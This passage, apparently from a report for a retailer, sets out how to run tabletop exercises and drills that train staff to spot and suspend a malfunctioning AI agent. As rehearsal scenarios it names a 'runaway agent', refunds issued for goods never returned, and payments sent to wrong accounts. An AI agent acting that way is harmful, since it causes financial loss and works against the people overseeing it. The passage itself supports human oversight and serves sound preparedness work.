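Managers should pass on the tabletop's decisions as ordinary instructions and let some weeks go by before the simulation. If the evening shift discusses a runaway agent on Monday and meets one on Wednesday, the discussion will have warned them. After the simulation, the rules can be revised in a shorter second discussion, and staff can then repeat the steps that failed.

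Pek and colleagues recommend building up from tabletops through drills to full-scale exercises, but they couldn't tell whether any of the 20 exercises in their review had done so. The advice is plausible but untested. FEMA also favours increasing complexity, but notes that this doesn't always mean going through the types of exercise in order. A company that has a clear rule but has never tried its off switch could reasonably start with a drill.

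Costs are hard to compare because hardly anyone publishes them. Zacharis and colleagues give planning times but no prices: 4 to 8 weeks for a tabletop, 16 to 32 for a drill and at least 32 for a full operational exercise. The tabletop figure is doubtful, because the same guide recommends starting at least six months ahead for every type of exercise, and its formula for planning time has a six-month minimum. The guide is also mainly for national and sector-wide exercises. Each of Foote and colleagues' hospital drills needed only an actor, an evaluator and up to two hospital employees, which is closer to what the retailer has in mind.

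The first simulation takes the most effort. Vykopal and colleagues found that once they had a working scenario, running it with a new group took little more. That makes it practical to repeat the simulation, but it also tempts organisers to use the same scenario for years.

### Learning to pass the exercise

A common and valid concern about repeated simulations is that teams learn to pass them without becoming better prepared. Staff will put on a good show if that is the goal. The Iranian health managers interviewed for *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises* described leaders who saw drills as a performance, along with weak evaluation tools and no plans for correcting what went wrong.

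Varying the symptoms, as in the unpredictable training that helped airline pilots, makes it harder for staff to pass by recognising a familiar fault. The organisers should also vary the date and the controllers' voices, or staff may learn when to expect a fault. Some sessions should contain no fault, so that staff can't pass simply by suspending the agent at the first sign of anything odd.

The retailer can also measure how much of the improvement carries over to unfamiliar faults by leaving one kind of fault out of the rehearsals. Suppose that after four rehearsals staff spot refunds for unreturned goods in six minutes, down from 22. The organisers then stage a fault that nobody has practised, in which the agent pays the right amounts into the wrong accounts. If staff notice it in eight minutes, they have probably learned to supervise the agent. If they take 25 minutes, they have learned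 to recognise only the fault they practised, and the organisers should report the 25-minute result to the board rather than the six-minute one.
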